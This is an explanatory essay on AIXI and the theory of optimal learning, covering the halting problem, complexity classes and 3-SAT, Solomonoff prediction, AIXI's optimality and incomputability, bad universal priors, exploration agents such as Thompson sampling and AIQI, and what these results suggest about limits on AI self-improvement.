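# AIXI, the intractability of optimal learning, and the limits of self-improvement

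## What does it mean for a learning problem to be unsolvable or too slow to solve?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learner, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It describes an agent that starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Computers could solve many simpler learning problems, but every known method can take impractically long on some inputs. These results are relevant to AI systems that help design other AI systems. If nobody can build the best possible learner, that might limit how far an AI can improve itself.

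Self-improvement here means an AI system's contribution to making itself or its successors more capable. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe the loop people have in mind, in which AI systems speed up AI research, the research yields faster or more capable systems, and those systems speed up the research again. They treat "Universal AI", the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence. They leave it as an open research question whether the frictions on the way there will be negligible or substantial.

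Most of the ideas are decades old. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a way of predicting any sequence of data by weighing all the programs that could have produced it, with short programs counting for more. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) expected that once a machine far surpassed human intellect, such machines would design all later ones, but he declined to guess what principles they would use. In 1996 David Wolpert published his no-free-lunch theorems, which show that every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Hutter then combined Solomonoff's prediction method with decision theory to produce AIXI.

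### Programs and the halting problem

In this theory, a program is a finite list of rules for a Turing machine, the imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. The device has an endless tape of squares, reads one square at a time, and is always in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Most computer scientists accept that this simple machine can compute anything that any computer can, given enough time and tape.

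Turing also worked out how to write one machine's rules on another machine's tape. A universal Turing machine reads those rules and carries them out step by step, so it can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. An ordinary laptop does much the same, storing its programs in memory as data. A program is therefore a string of symbols with a measurable length, which matters for the theory of learning.

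Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that determines, correctly and in finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

No method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a short proof. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts on its own text, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it halts if H's output is "loops" and loops if H's output is "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

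Better hardware can't solve the halting problem, because the definition of a Turing machine already allows unlimited time and memory. No method can be right about every program, but one could be right about enormous numbers of them, including many that obviously halt and many that obviously don't.

### Incomputable, intractable or expensive

When somebody calls a kind of learning "impossible", it is worth asking which of three claims they are making.

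A problem is incomputable if no program produces the exact answer in every case, however long it runs. The halting problem and AIXI are both incomputable.

A problem is intractable if a program can solve it but the time needed grows too fast as the problem gets larger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, theorists usually count a problem as feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. A problem whose steps grow like 2ⁿ traditionally counts as intractable.

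Other problems are just expensive. The computation they need grows manageably with the size of the problem but is still large, though its cost tends to fall over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively by their own account, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

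The same fall in prices helps very little with an intractable problem. Suppose a method needs 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n, and computing gets four times cheaper every year. The same money then pays for an input that is larger by only two each year, or twelve after six years. If the method needed n² steps instead, the input could be 64 times as large after six years.

### 3-SAT, P and NP

The standard example of a problem that seems to be intractable is 3-SAT. It starts with some variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses, each of which mentions at most three of them. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Here is a case with four variables:

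(a or b or c) and (not a or b or d) and (not b or not c or d) and (not a or not b or not d)

Four variables have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings. Each clause fails for exactly one combination of its three variables, and the fourth variable can be true or false, so each clause rules out two settings. No two of these four clauses rule out the same setting, so together they rule out eight and leave eight that work. One working setting has a and d true and b and c false.

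Anyone can do this by hand in a few minutes. But each additional variable doubles the number of settings, and practical problems such as scheduling a conference or designing a circuit board can involve much larger cases. Methods faster than trying every setting have existed for a long time. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985, whose running time grows like 1.618ⁿ (the base is the golden ratio) multiplied by the length of the formula. The table below leaves out that multiplier and assumes a billion steps a second. It includes n³ for comparison, though nobody knows a method for 3-SAT that fast.

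| Variables | n³ steps | 1.618ⁿ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 28 seconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 25,000 years | 40 trillion years |

With ten variables, the exponential methods are no slower than the polynomial one. Asymptotic running time describes how the number of steps grows as n becomes large, and it ignores constant factors. A method that takes 1,000n² steps therefore ranks as faster than one that takes n³/1,000, although it is slower for every input smaller than a million. Comparing methods at a particular problem size requires the constants as well.

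P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to put together but only a glance to check. 3-SAT is in NP because a computer can check a setting of the variables by going through the clauses one at a time.

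3-SAT is also NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Lecture slides from Stanford University sketch the reason for satisfiability in general. Every problem in NP has a program that checks its solutions, and for each instance of the problem, one can write a polynomial-size formula that is satisfiable exactly when there is a solution the program accepts. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Splitting long clauses into short ones extends the result to 3-SAT.

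Another problem in this family is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, an example the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that it is slow to solve only if P and NP are different, which no one has proved. Fortnow believes that they are different but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He also points out that the answer might not match what is practical. If P equals NP, the algorithm that shows it could be too slow ever to use, and if they differ, solvers and neural networks could still work well on the problems people care about.

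Many theorists used to assume the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, under which 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, n. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that it is false. For any positive ε, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time that grows like 2^(εn), apart from a polynomial factor. Cook adds that, as far as anyone knows, the problem still takes more than polynomial time.

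Theorists have proved a few problems intractable without relying on any unproved assumption. One is working out who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board, which is computable but takes exponential time with every possible algorithm.

### Which inputs, and how good an answer?

All of these running times are worst cases, meaning the number of steps the algorithm takes on the slowest input of each size. Average-case difficulty, which is measured over inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, can be very different.

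Trial division, the schoolbook way to find a factor of a number, is fast for most numbers but extremely slow for some. It tries dividing by 2, then 3, and so on. Dividing by 2 finds a factor for half of all whole numbers, and dividing by 3 finds one for another sixth. But the method would take impractically long on a 400-digit number that is the product of two primes of similar length. Cryptographers choose such numbers because they are hard to factor.

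An average measure of difficulty is only as informative as the distribution of inputs behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* record a common observation that the worst case is often the more reliable measure, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions, presumably about which inputs turn up.

The difficulty also depends on how good the answer has to be. Suppose every clause in a 3-SAT formula mentions three different variables, and we set each variable by tossing a coin. Each clause fails with probability one in eight, so on average seven-eighths of the clauses hold without any search. Satisfying every clause is NP-hard, and Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed improvement on seven-eighths, however small. Some other problems are easier to approximate, but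 showing which ones takes a separate proof for each.

### Learning from data

The problems so far were stated in full from the start, but a learner has only some data and has to guess what produced them.

Suppose the data are the digits 01010101. One hypothesis is that the digits alternate forever, another that somebody is tossing a fair coin. A prior is the probability that the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data: say 1 per cent for alternation and 99 per cent for the coin. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability after the data:

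P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

Alternation makes these eight digits certain, while the coin produces them one time in 256, so seeing them raises the probability of alternation from 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. Updating in this way can overcome a very sceptical prior, but it can't raise a prior of zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could still change his mind.

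A third hypothesis is that the first eight digits alternate and the rest are all zeros. It fits the data exactly as well as endless alternation does, so these eight digits can't distinguish the two. Most people still prefer endless alternation. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. A Bayesian learner gets this bias from its prior, while other learners get it from something else, such as the form of the rules they can represent.

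One candidate for a bias is simplicity, which Kolmogorov complexity makes precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating digits have a very low complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Turing machine that prints an endless alternation using only two of its rules. A million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is usually no way to produce them that is much shorter than listing them all. The exact figure depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

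An agent acts as well as predicts, and its actions affect what it sees next. Reinforcement learning describes this as a repeating cycle in which the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. For a program that plays chess, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, each reading the tape on which the other writes. Everything that has happened so far may affect what either does next, and the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over its lifetime.

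If an agent knew exactly how its environment worked, and its lifetime and options were finite, it could compare every possible way of behaving and choose the best. Hutter considers this problem trivial because the environment is assumed to be known. Unlimited computing power would also make perfect chess and 3-SAT trivial. Hutter argues that driving a car or surviving in nature would still be hard, because even defining those problems properly is a challenge. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to start from a prior over environments, and AIXI is the agent that results when this prior covers every computable environment.

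## How does AIXI choose its actions, and in what sense is it optimal?

AIXI combines a prior over computable environments with a planning procedure. The prior began as a way to predict sequences that the predictor can't influence, and it is easiest to understand in that setting.

### Predicting a sequence

Suppose we toss a coin to produce each bit of a program and run the result on a universal Turing machine. Most such programs print nothing useful, but a few print the digits of pi, or alternate 0 and 1 for ever. Solomonoff's universal prior gives each string x the probability that the machine's output starts with x. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so

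M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a program it already includes.

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing 1 next. As data come in, programs whose output doesn't match drop out, and the others keep their relative weights. This is Bayes' rule applied to programs. After eight alternating digits, a program that alternates forever gets more weight than one that switches to zeros, because the second program has to specify where the switch happens. If that takes ten more bits, the second program gets 1/1,024 as much weight.

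Suppose some program of K bits prints the whole sequence, and we always guess the bit with more weight. When we guess wrong, the correct bit had at most half of the weight, so we eliminate at least half. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and it can't fall below 2^(−K) because that program is never eliminated. We therefore make at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is. Leike's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives this bound.

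Many sequences are partly random, and then even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes. Call its expected number of mistakes E, assuming that it always guesses the likelier bit. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, proved that the Solomonoff predictor's expected number of mistakes over the same stretch is less than

E + H + √(4EH + H²)

Here H is at most 0.69 times the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. H stays bounded as the sequence gets longer, so the excess over E grows at most in proportion to √E. Suppose the shortest program is 100 bits long, and ignore the constant. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes 10,000 mistakes, the universal predictor makes at most about 1,740 more. If the first makes a million, the second makes at most about 16,700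 more, or 1.7 per cent. The theorem assumes only that some program can compute the true probabilities.

Hutter also applies this to a gambling game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with the colours swapped, and follows a fixed rule to decide which to throw. Each round costs $3 and a correct guess returns $5. A player who knows the rule always bets on the more likely colour and makes 33 cents a round on average. The Solomonoff predictor, which doesn't know the rule, is guaranteed a positive expected profit after about 230 rounds for every bit in the rule's description, plus a constant. For a simple rule, that is a few thousand rounds. Even ideal learning takes this long because the dice are noisy and the profit margin is thin.

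### From sequences to environments

An environment reacts to what the agent does, so each hypothesis has to be a program that takes actions as input. The observation and reward that it prints at each step together make up a percept. AIXI gives each such program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). The weight of a series of percepts e₁…eₘ, given the actions a₁…aₘ, is

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over the programs q that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ

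Each of these programs is deterministic, but the mixture ξ also covers random environments. One can also write ξ as a weighted average of all computable probabilistic environments, where each environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)) and K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The two versions can give different values, but each is within a constant factor of the other.

Now suppose the agent is at step k and its lifetime ends at step m. AIXI's next action is

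aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[eₖ] max[aₖ₊₁] Σ[eₖ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The brackets show which variable each operation runs over. Argmax picks the action that maximizes the expression to its right, and max gives the maximum value. Each Σ sums the results over all possible percepts. The r's are the rewards in the percepts from now until the end. The history up to step k−1 is what actually happened, so programs inconsistent with it contribute nothing.

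AIXI plans backward from the last step to the present. It multiplies the total reward in each possible future by that future's weight under ξ, then adds up the results over the possible last percepts. It picks the best last action for each situation that could arise, then repeats the sum and the choice for each earlier step until it reaches the present. Computer scientists call this expectimax. An agent that knows its environment would do the same calculation, and differs from AIXI only in using the true probabilities instead of ξ.

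Hutter regards the lifetime m, or horizon, as the only significantly arbitrary setting. An agent that looked only one step ahead would be terrible at chess, because the reward comes at the end of the game. Later versions of the theory often let the agent live forever and discount distant rewards so that the total stays finite.

### Two buttons

To illustrate the formula, suppose only two environments fit the history so far. The first comes from a three-bit program and has weight 1/8, and the second comes from a four-bit program and has weight 1/16. In both, a safe button gives a reward of 0.6. A risky button always gives a reward of 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

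Only the ratio of the weights affects the choice, so we can divide each by their sum, 3/16, to get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. For a single press, the risky button is worth 1/3 on average and the safe one 0.6.

With two steps left, pressing safe twice gives 1.20. Pressing risky first settles which environment this is. With probability 1/3 it pays 1, and the agent presses it again for a total of 2. With probability 2/3 it pays 0, and the agent goes back to the safe button for a total of 0.6. The average is 1.07, so AIXI plays safe. More steps leave more time to use what the first press reveals:

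| Steps left | Always safe | Risky first, then the better button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.93 |

At three steps the choices tie and the definition allows either. From four steps on, AIXI tries the risky button.

The agent explores because each max in the formula is taken after the earlier percepts are known, so later actions can depend on what earlier ones revealed. The formula contains no separate reward for curiosity. If the agent had to fix all four presses in advance, one risky press and three safe ones would average 2.13, which is worse than the 2.40 from four safe presses. Being able to change course adds 0.40, raising the average from 2.13 to 2.53.

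### What AIXI is guaranteed to achieve

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, because it is the policy (a rule that picks an action for every possible history) with the highest expected reward under the mixture ξ. Hutter compares it to standard Bayesian solutions for slot machines with unknown odds, which statisticians widely regard as optimal for the same reason. How much this optimality matters in the real environment depends on the prior.

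AIXI also learns to predict the consequences of its actions. As it acts, its estimate of its future reward converges to the true value, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Hutter gives two examples that rule out a bound like E + O(√E) for rewards. In the first, one of the agent's two possible first actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever action an agent picks, there is an environment where it then gets 0 forever.

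In the second example, which works like a combination lock, exactly one of about a million possible actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A program needs only about 20 bits to specify the right action, so a predictor of a sequence this simple would make at most about 20 mistakes, plus a constant. But an agent may have to try nearly all million actions, because each failed action rules out only one possibility, whereas each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight. In the worst case, the number of failures for any agent grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment.

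AIXI's performance depends on which environments are possible. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward per step approaches that of the best policy for that environment. Hutter reports a theorem that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is a Bayesian agent whose mixture covers that class. Classes with self-optimising policies include repeated games, prediction problems, slot machines with fixed odds, and finite environments where no action has permanent consequences. No such policy exists for the class of all computable environments, because it contains the two-action example above.

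It is easy to read too much into the theorem. A result about an agent with a narrower mixture doesn't automatically apply to AIXI, whose mixture covers all computable environments. Leike adds that there has been a lot of confusion about whose history the theorem refers to. It refers to the Bayesian agent's history, so the comparison policies have to do well from whatever situation that agent has got itself into, and a policy that does well only after its own careful exploration doesn't count.

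For the full class, Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI can permanently settle for less reward than it could get. In his example, a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while exploring gives zero reward for so long that AIXI loses nearly all the reward that matters. If AIXI kept exploring for ever, its expected reward each time would fall towards zero. The familiar action would still have a positive expected reward, because the true environment always keeps some positive weight and gives 1/2 for that action. AIXI maximises expected reward, so it must stop exploring at some point. In another environment that is identical up to that point but afterwards has a reward of 1 along the unexplored path, AIXI never finds that reward and falls short by 1/2 for ever. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

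### The Legg-Hutter intelligence score

The same mixture gives a way to score any agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to define machine intelligence formally, starting from the idea that it is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν

where w(ν) is the weight 2^(−K(ν)) and V(π, ν) is the reward that π can expect in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two button environments were the only ones, always pressing safe would score 3/16 × 0.6, or about 0.11. AIXI with ten steps to live would score 0.13.

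AIXI gets the highest possible score because that score is the quantity it maximises. No agent can get exactly 1, since some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. With discounting, some computable policies come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, although AIXI is incomputable. Such a policy could follow a table of AIXI's first thousand or million moves, then act arbitrarily once the remaining rewards hardly count. This table exists, although nobody knows how to write it.

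*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simple environments more weight. Even people who accept Occam's razor face a problem, because how simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it.

### Bad universal machines

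The choice of universal machine has a limited effect on prediction. Switching machines raises a sequence's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them, so the bound on mistakes rises by no more than that length. Hutter expected AIXI to depend only slightly on the machine too.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI's behaviour has no such protection. We can see why by adding a third environment, with weight 1/16, to the two-button example. Its safe button also gives 0.6, but one press of the risky button means a reward of 0 for ever, whatever the agent does next. The probabilities are now 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With m steps left, the expected total reward is 0.6m for always playing safe and 0.55m − 0.3 for trying the risky button. Playing safe is better for every m, so AIXI never presses the risky button. The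 safe button gives 0.6 in all three environments, so pressing it never changes the probabilities. If the second environment is the real one, AIXI gets 0.6 a step for ever when it could have got 1.

Leike and Hutter do this for any computable policy. They pick a policy π, such as "always do nothing", and a small number ε. Then they build an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from it. Their new prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, mixes this environment with ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. An agent that follows π sees the same percepts in either case, so the ratio never changes. Departing from π yields an average reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI follows π as long as π's expected reward stays above ε.

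With ε at 0.01, AIXI would stay with a policy worth 0.02 out of a possible 1. The machine that produces this prior needs only about seven extra bits to run the old machine's programs, so the bound on prediction mistakes rises by only about seven. A predictor can recover from a bad prior because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of what it does, so a bad prior can keep it away from the evidence that would correct it.

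The damage can occur even in prediction tasks if AIXI plans far ahead. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and π gets every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If it looks only one step ahead, it predicts properly again because it ignores later punishment.

A second construction makes every action look equally good. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter define a machine that uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all programs, every sequence of actions has the same expected rewards, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This construction is more fragile than the first because it fails if the lifetime is extended without changing the machine.

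The intelligence score has the same problem. Whichever machine is used to define the score, an AIXI built on some other machine gets almost the lowest possible score. And any computable policy, including "do nothing", gets almost the highest possible score if the right machine is used to define it.

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy. Any two different policies, A and B, choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what A does, and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B in this environment, so B doesn't do at least as well as A in every environment.

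Hutter claimed that AIXI should turn out to be universally optimal, but Leike concludes that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain" and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of prior.

The constructions prove that bad machines exist, but not that an ordinary programming language would be one. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, but nobody has a definition of "natural" that would exclude them. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. One could instead allow only machines with a short translator to and from some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

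### Adding exploration

Another response is to use a different agent. AIXI gets stuck because it explores only when its prior makes exploring look worthwhile, and other agents explore more.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) behaves like AIXI most of the time, but when it could expect to learn more than a certain amount about its environment, it spends a while maximising what it learns instead of its reward. If its horizon doesn't grow too fast, its average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses.

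Thompson sampling is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then updates the probabilities and draws again. Leike proved that its expected shortfall also goes to zero. Intuitively, an environment that is too optimistic loses probability because acting on it brings less reward than it predicts. One that is too pessimistic may keep its probability for some time, but it loses some whenever the agent draws a better environment and earns more than the pessimistic one allows. This keeps happening because the true environment always has a chance of being drawn.

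In the example with three button environments, Thompson sampling at first has a one-in-four chance of drawing the second environment, in which case it presses the risky button. If the second environment is real, the agent soon earns a reward of 1 per step, while AIXI would earn 0.6 per step forever. If the third is real, the agent ends up earning nothing forever, and AIXI's caution would have been the better choice.

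The extra exploration can also be wasteful. Leike describes a row of levers in which the first is known to pay nearly 1, exactly one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay 0. With 100 unknown levers, 100 steps and a first lever that pays 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first lever and earns 1 less in total than an agent that knows which lever pays 1. Thompson sampling tries unknown levers until it finds the one that pays 1, and earns about 50 less.

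These agents satisfy asymptotic optimality, which concerns only what happens in the long run. An agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because all its actions are equally bad. To be sure of qualifying, an agent also has to investigate every possible trap, since any of them might lead to high reward. As Leike puts it, either the agent gets caught in a trap or it isn't asymptotically optimal. He also proves that if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes, and the discounting meets certain conditions, Thompson sampling's total loss grows more slowly than time, so its loss per step goes to zero. When recovery isn't always possible, nobody has a fully satisfying definition of an optimal agent.

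### AIQI, a universal agent without a model of its environment

All of the agents above maintain probabilities for different environments. Much of practical reinforcement learning is instead model-free, meaning that it learns directly how much reward tends to follow each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to be close to optimal in the long run in general environments.

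For each available action, AIQI predicts the return, which is the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps, rounded to one of M levels. It does this by mixing many possible return-predictors according to Bayes' rule, much as Solomonoff's method mixes programs. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

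Learning is harder because returns arrive late. An agent predicting 900 steps ahead doesn't yet know how its last 899 predictions turned out. Kim and Lee solve this with N separate predictors that take turns, where N is at least the horizon H. Each one predicts once every N steps, and by then the outcome of its previous prediction is known.

For any tolerance ε, AIQI provably has settings that make its shortfall from the best possible policy settle at or below ε, with probability 1, in every environment in the chosen class. This property is called strong asymptotic ε-optimality. AIXI can't achieve it across all computable environments when ε is below 1/4, because no deterministic policy can. AIQI also provably comes within ε of Bayes-optimal behaviour, AIXI's own standard, in the long run.

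For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 1 per cent a step, the theorem requires AIQI to take random actions at most once in 10,000 steps, round returns to at least 10,000 levels, predict about 920 steps ahead and use roughly 1,300 separate predictors. The theorem does not bound how long AIQI takes to get within the tolerance.

The proof needs one substantial assumption, called a grain of truth: the class of return-predictors must include the correct one. This assumption is circular, because the correct predictor depends on how AIQI behaves, and AIQI's behaviour depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee point to a known solution using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

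AIQI can also do worse than AIXI when it has to learn from a history of another agent's choices. AIXI does as well as possible in the long run whenever some policy could. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI sometimes doesn't, because it learns what each action was worth to the other agent, which may have played badly after good opening moves.

AIQI's random actions don't avoid traps either. With two buttons and the settings above, it would press each button by chance about once in 20,000 steps. If one button led to zero reward forever, AIQI would eventually press it, and its shortfall would be zero from then on.

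## Why can no computer run AIXI exactly?

AIXI runs into the halting problem in two places. Its prior is a sum over programs, and no method can determine for every program whether it will ever print the data seen so far. To choose an action, AIXI compares the expected rewards of different actions, but a computer can only approximate these rewards and may never determine which is larger.

A computer can approximate the universal prior M(x) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and starting new ones as it goes. Whenever a program's output starts with x, the computer adds that program's weight to a running total. The total converges to M(x) from below. But more programs might still produce output starting with x later, so the computer can never compute how far the total is below M(x).

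Anyone who knew M(x) exactly could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts, they could write a version that prints x if it halts. Suppose that version is 100 bits long, so its weight is 2^(−100). They would add up weights as before until the total was less than 2^(−100) short of M(x). If that version hadn't printed x by then, it never would, because its weight would push the total above M(x).

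As the computer finds more programs, its estimates of the prior only rise, but its estimates of the probability that the next bit is 1 can rise and fall as they converge. This is because that probability is a ratio of two growing totals. Suppose the programs found so far that print x and then a 0 have a total weight of 1/8, and those that print x and then a 1 have a total weight of 1/16. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 1/3. If the computer next finds a three-bit program that prints x and then a 1, the estimate rises to 3/5. If it then finds a two-bit program that prints x and then a 0, the estimate falls back to 1/3.

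### The diagonal proof

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is incomputable no matter which universal machine defines its prior. The argument resembles the halting problem proof, in which a program did the opposite of what H predicted.

Suppose AIXI were computable, so that some program π always output AIXI's next action. Then we could write an environment that runs π on the history so far and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what π does. Once the agent does anything else, the reward is 1 at every step from then on. This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight, say one in a million.

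AIXI follows π by assumption, so in this environment it always gets 0. Its estimate of its own future reward converges to the true value, so the estimate (as an average per step) eventually falls below one in a million. A different action is then worth at least one in a million, because it leads to a reward of 1 forever in this environment, and the environment has matched every percept so far, so its probability is still at least its original weight. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward, so it would depart from π. This contradicts the assumption, so π can't exist.

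### Levels of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how much help a computer would need to solve them. Level 1 contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve alone. At level 2 the computer also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. This oracle doesn't work for programs that use it, since such a program could again do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicted. Level 3 therefore adds a stronger oracle that covers those programs, level 4 adds an even stronger one, and so on. These levels are written Δ⁰₁, Δ⁰₂, Δ⁰₃ and Δ⁰₄, and each includes the ones below it.

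Level 2 consists of exactly the limit-computable problems, including the halting problem. A program can provisionally answer "no" while it runs another program, then switch to "yes" if that program halts. It changes its answer at most once and is always right in the end, although nobody can tell when a "no" is final.

Determining whether a program will keep printing output forever requires level 3. A halting oracle can determine whether another output will follow a given one, but it can answer only one such question at a time, and there are infinitely many.

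Leike and Hutter derived upper bounds on the level of several versions of AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy. "Within ε" means that after every history, the agent's expected reward is less than ε below the best possible. This is a stricter requirement than getting a high intelligence score, which some computable agents can do.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI as usually defined, infinite lifetime with discounting | 4 | 3 |
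| AIXI as usually defined, finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with a recursive value function, either lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the environment and the discounting are computable. In that case an agent can plan almost optimally on an ordinary computer, because it can ignore rewards too distant to matter much. The calculation might take too long to be practical, but it would finish. So the extra levels in the other rows come from not knowing the environment.

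Some of the bounds can't be improved much. For certain universal machines, the usual AIXI with an infinite lifetime is above level 2, even if we accept a loss of ε, so no ordinary program can approach its behaviour in the limit. For every universal machine, Leike and Hutter have proved only the weaker result that AIXI is incomputable.

### Ties and endings

Exact optimality is a level harder to compute because plans can tie. With three steps left in the two-button example, both plans were worth exactly 1.80. But a computer that approximates the two values might have 1.79 and 1.81 at first, then 1.81 and 1.80 later. If one plan were really better, its estimate would eventually become the higher one and stay higher. In a tie, the order of the estimates can keep changing forever, so a program that always outputs the action that currently looks best may never settle on one.

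Accepting a small loss, ε, solves this problem. A program could, for example, keep its current choice until another action looks better by some fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly settled, each switch is an improvement of some minimum size, so the program can't keep switching forever. Leike and Hutter point out that ε can shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate.

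The other extra level comes from programs that stop printing percepts, which we can think of as environments that end. The usual definition of AIXI for an infinite lifetime takes the weighted sum of rewards over all histories of length m and lets m go to infinity. A history that ends drops out of this sum, along with its rewards. In effect, AIXI counts only the rewards it would get in futures where it survives for ever. To identify those futures, a computer would have to determine which programs go on printing for ever, and that is a level 3 problem.

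This definition can also lead to odd choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The usual AIXI picks 0.01. Leike and Hutter explain the definition as a natural adaptation of the way programs search ahead in games like chess, where the problem of environments that end doesn't come up.

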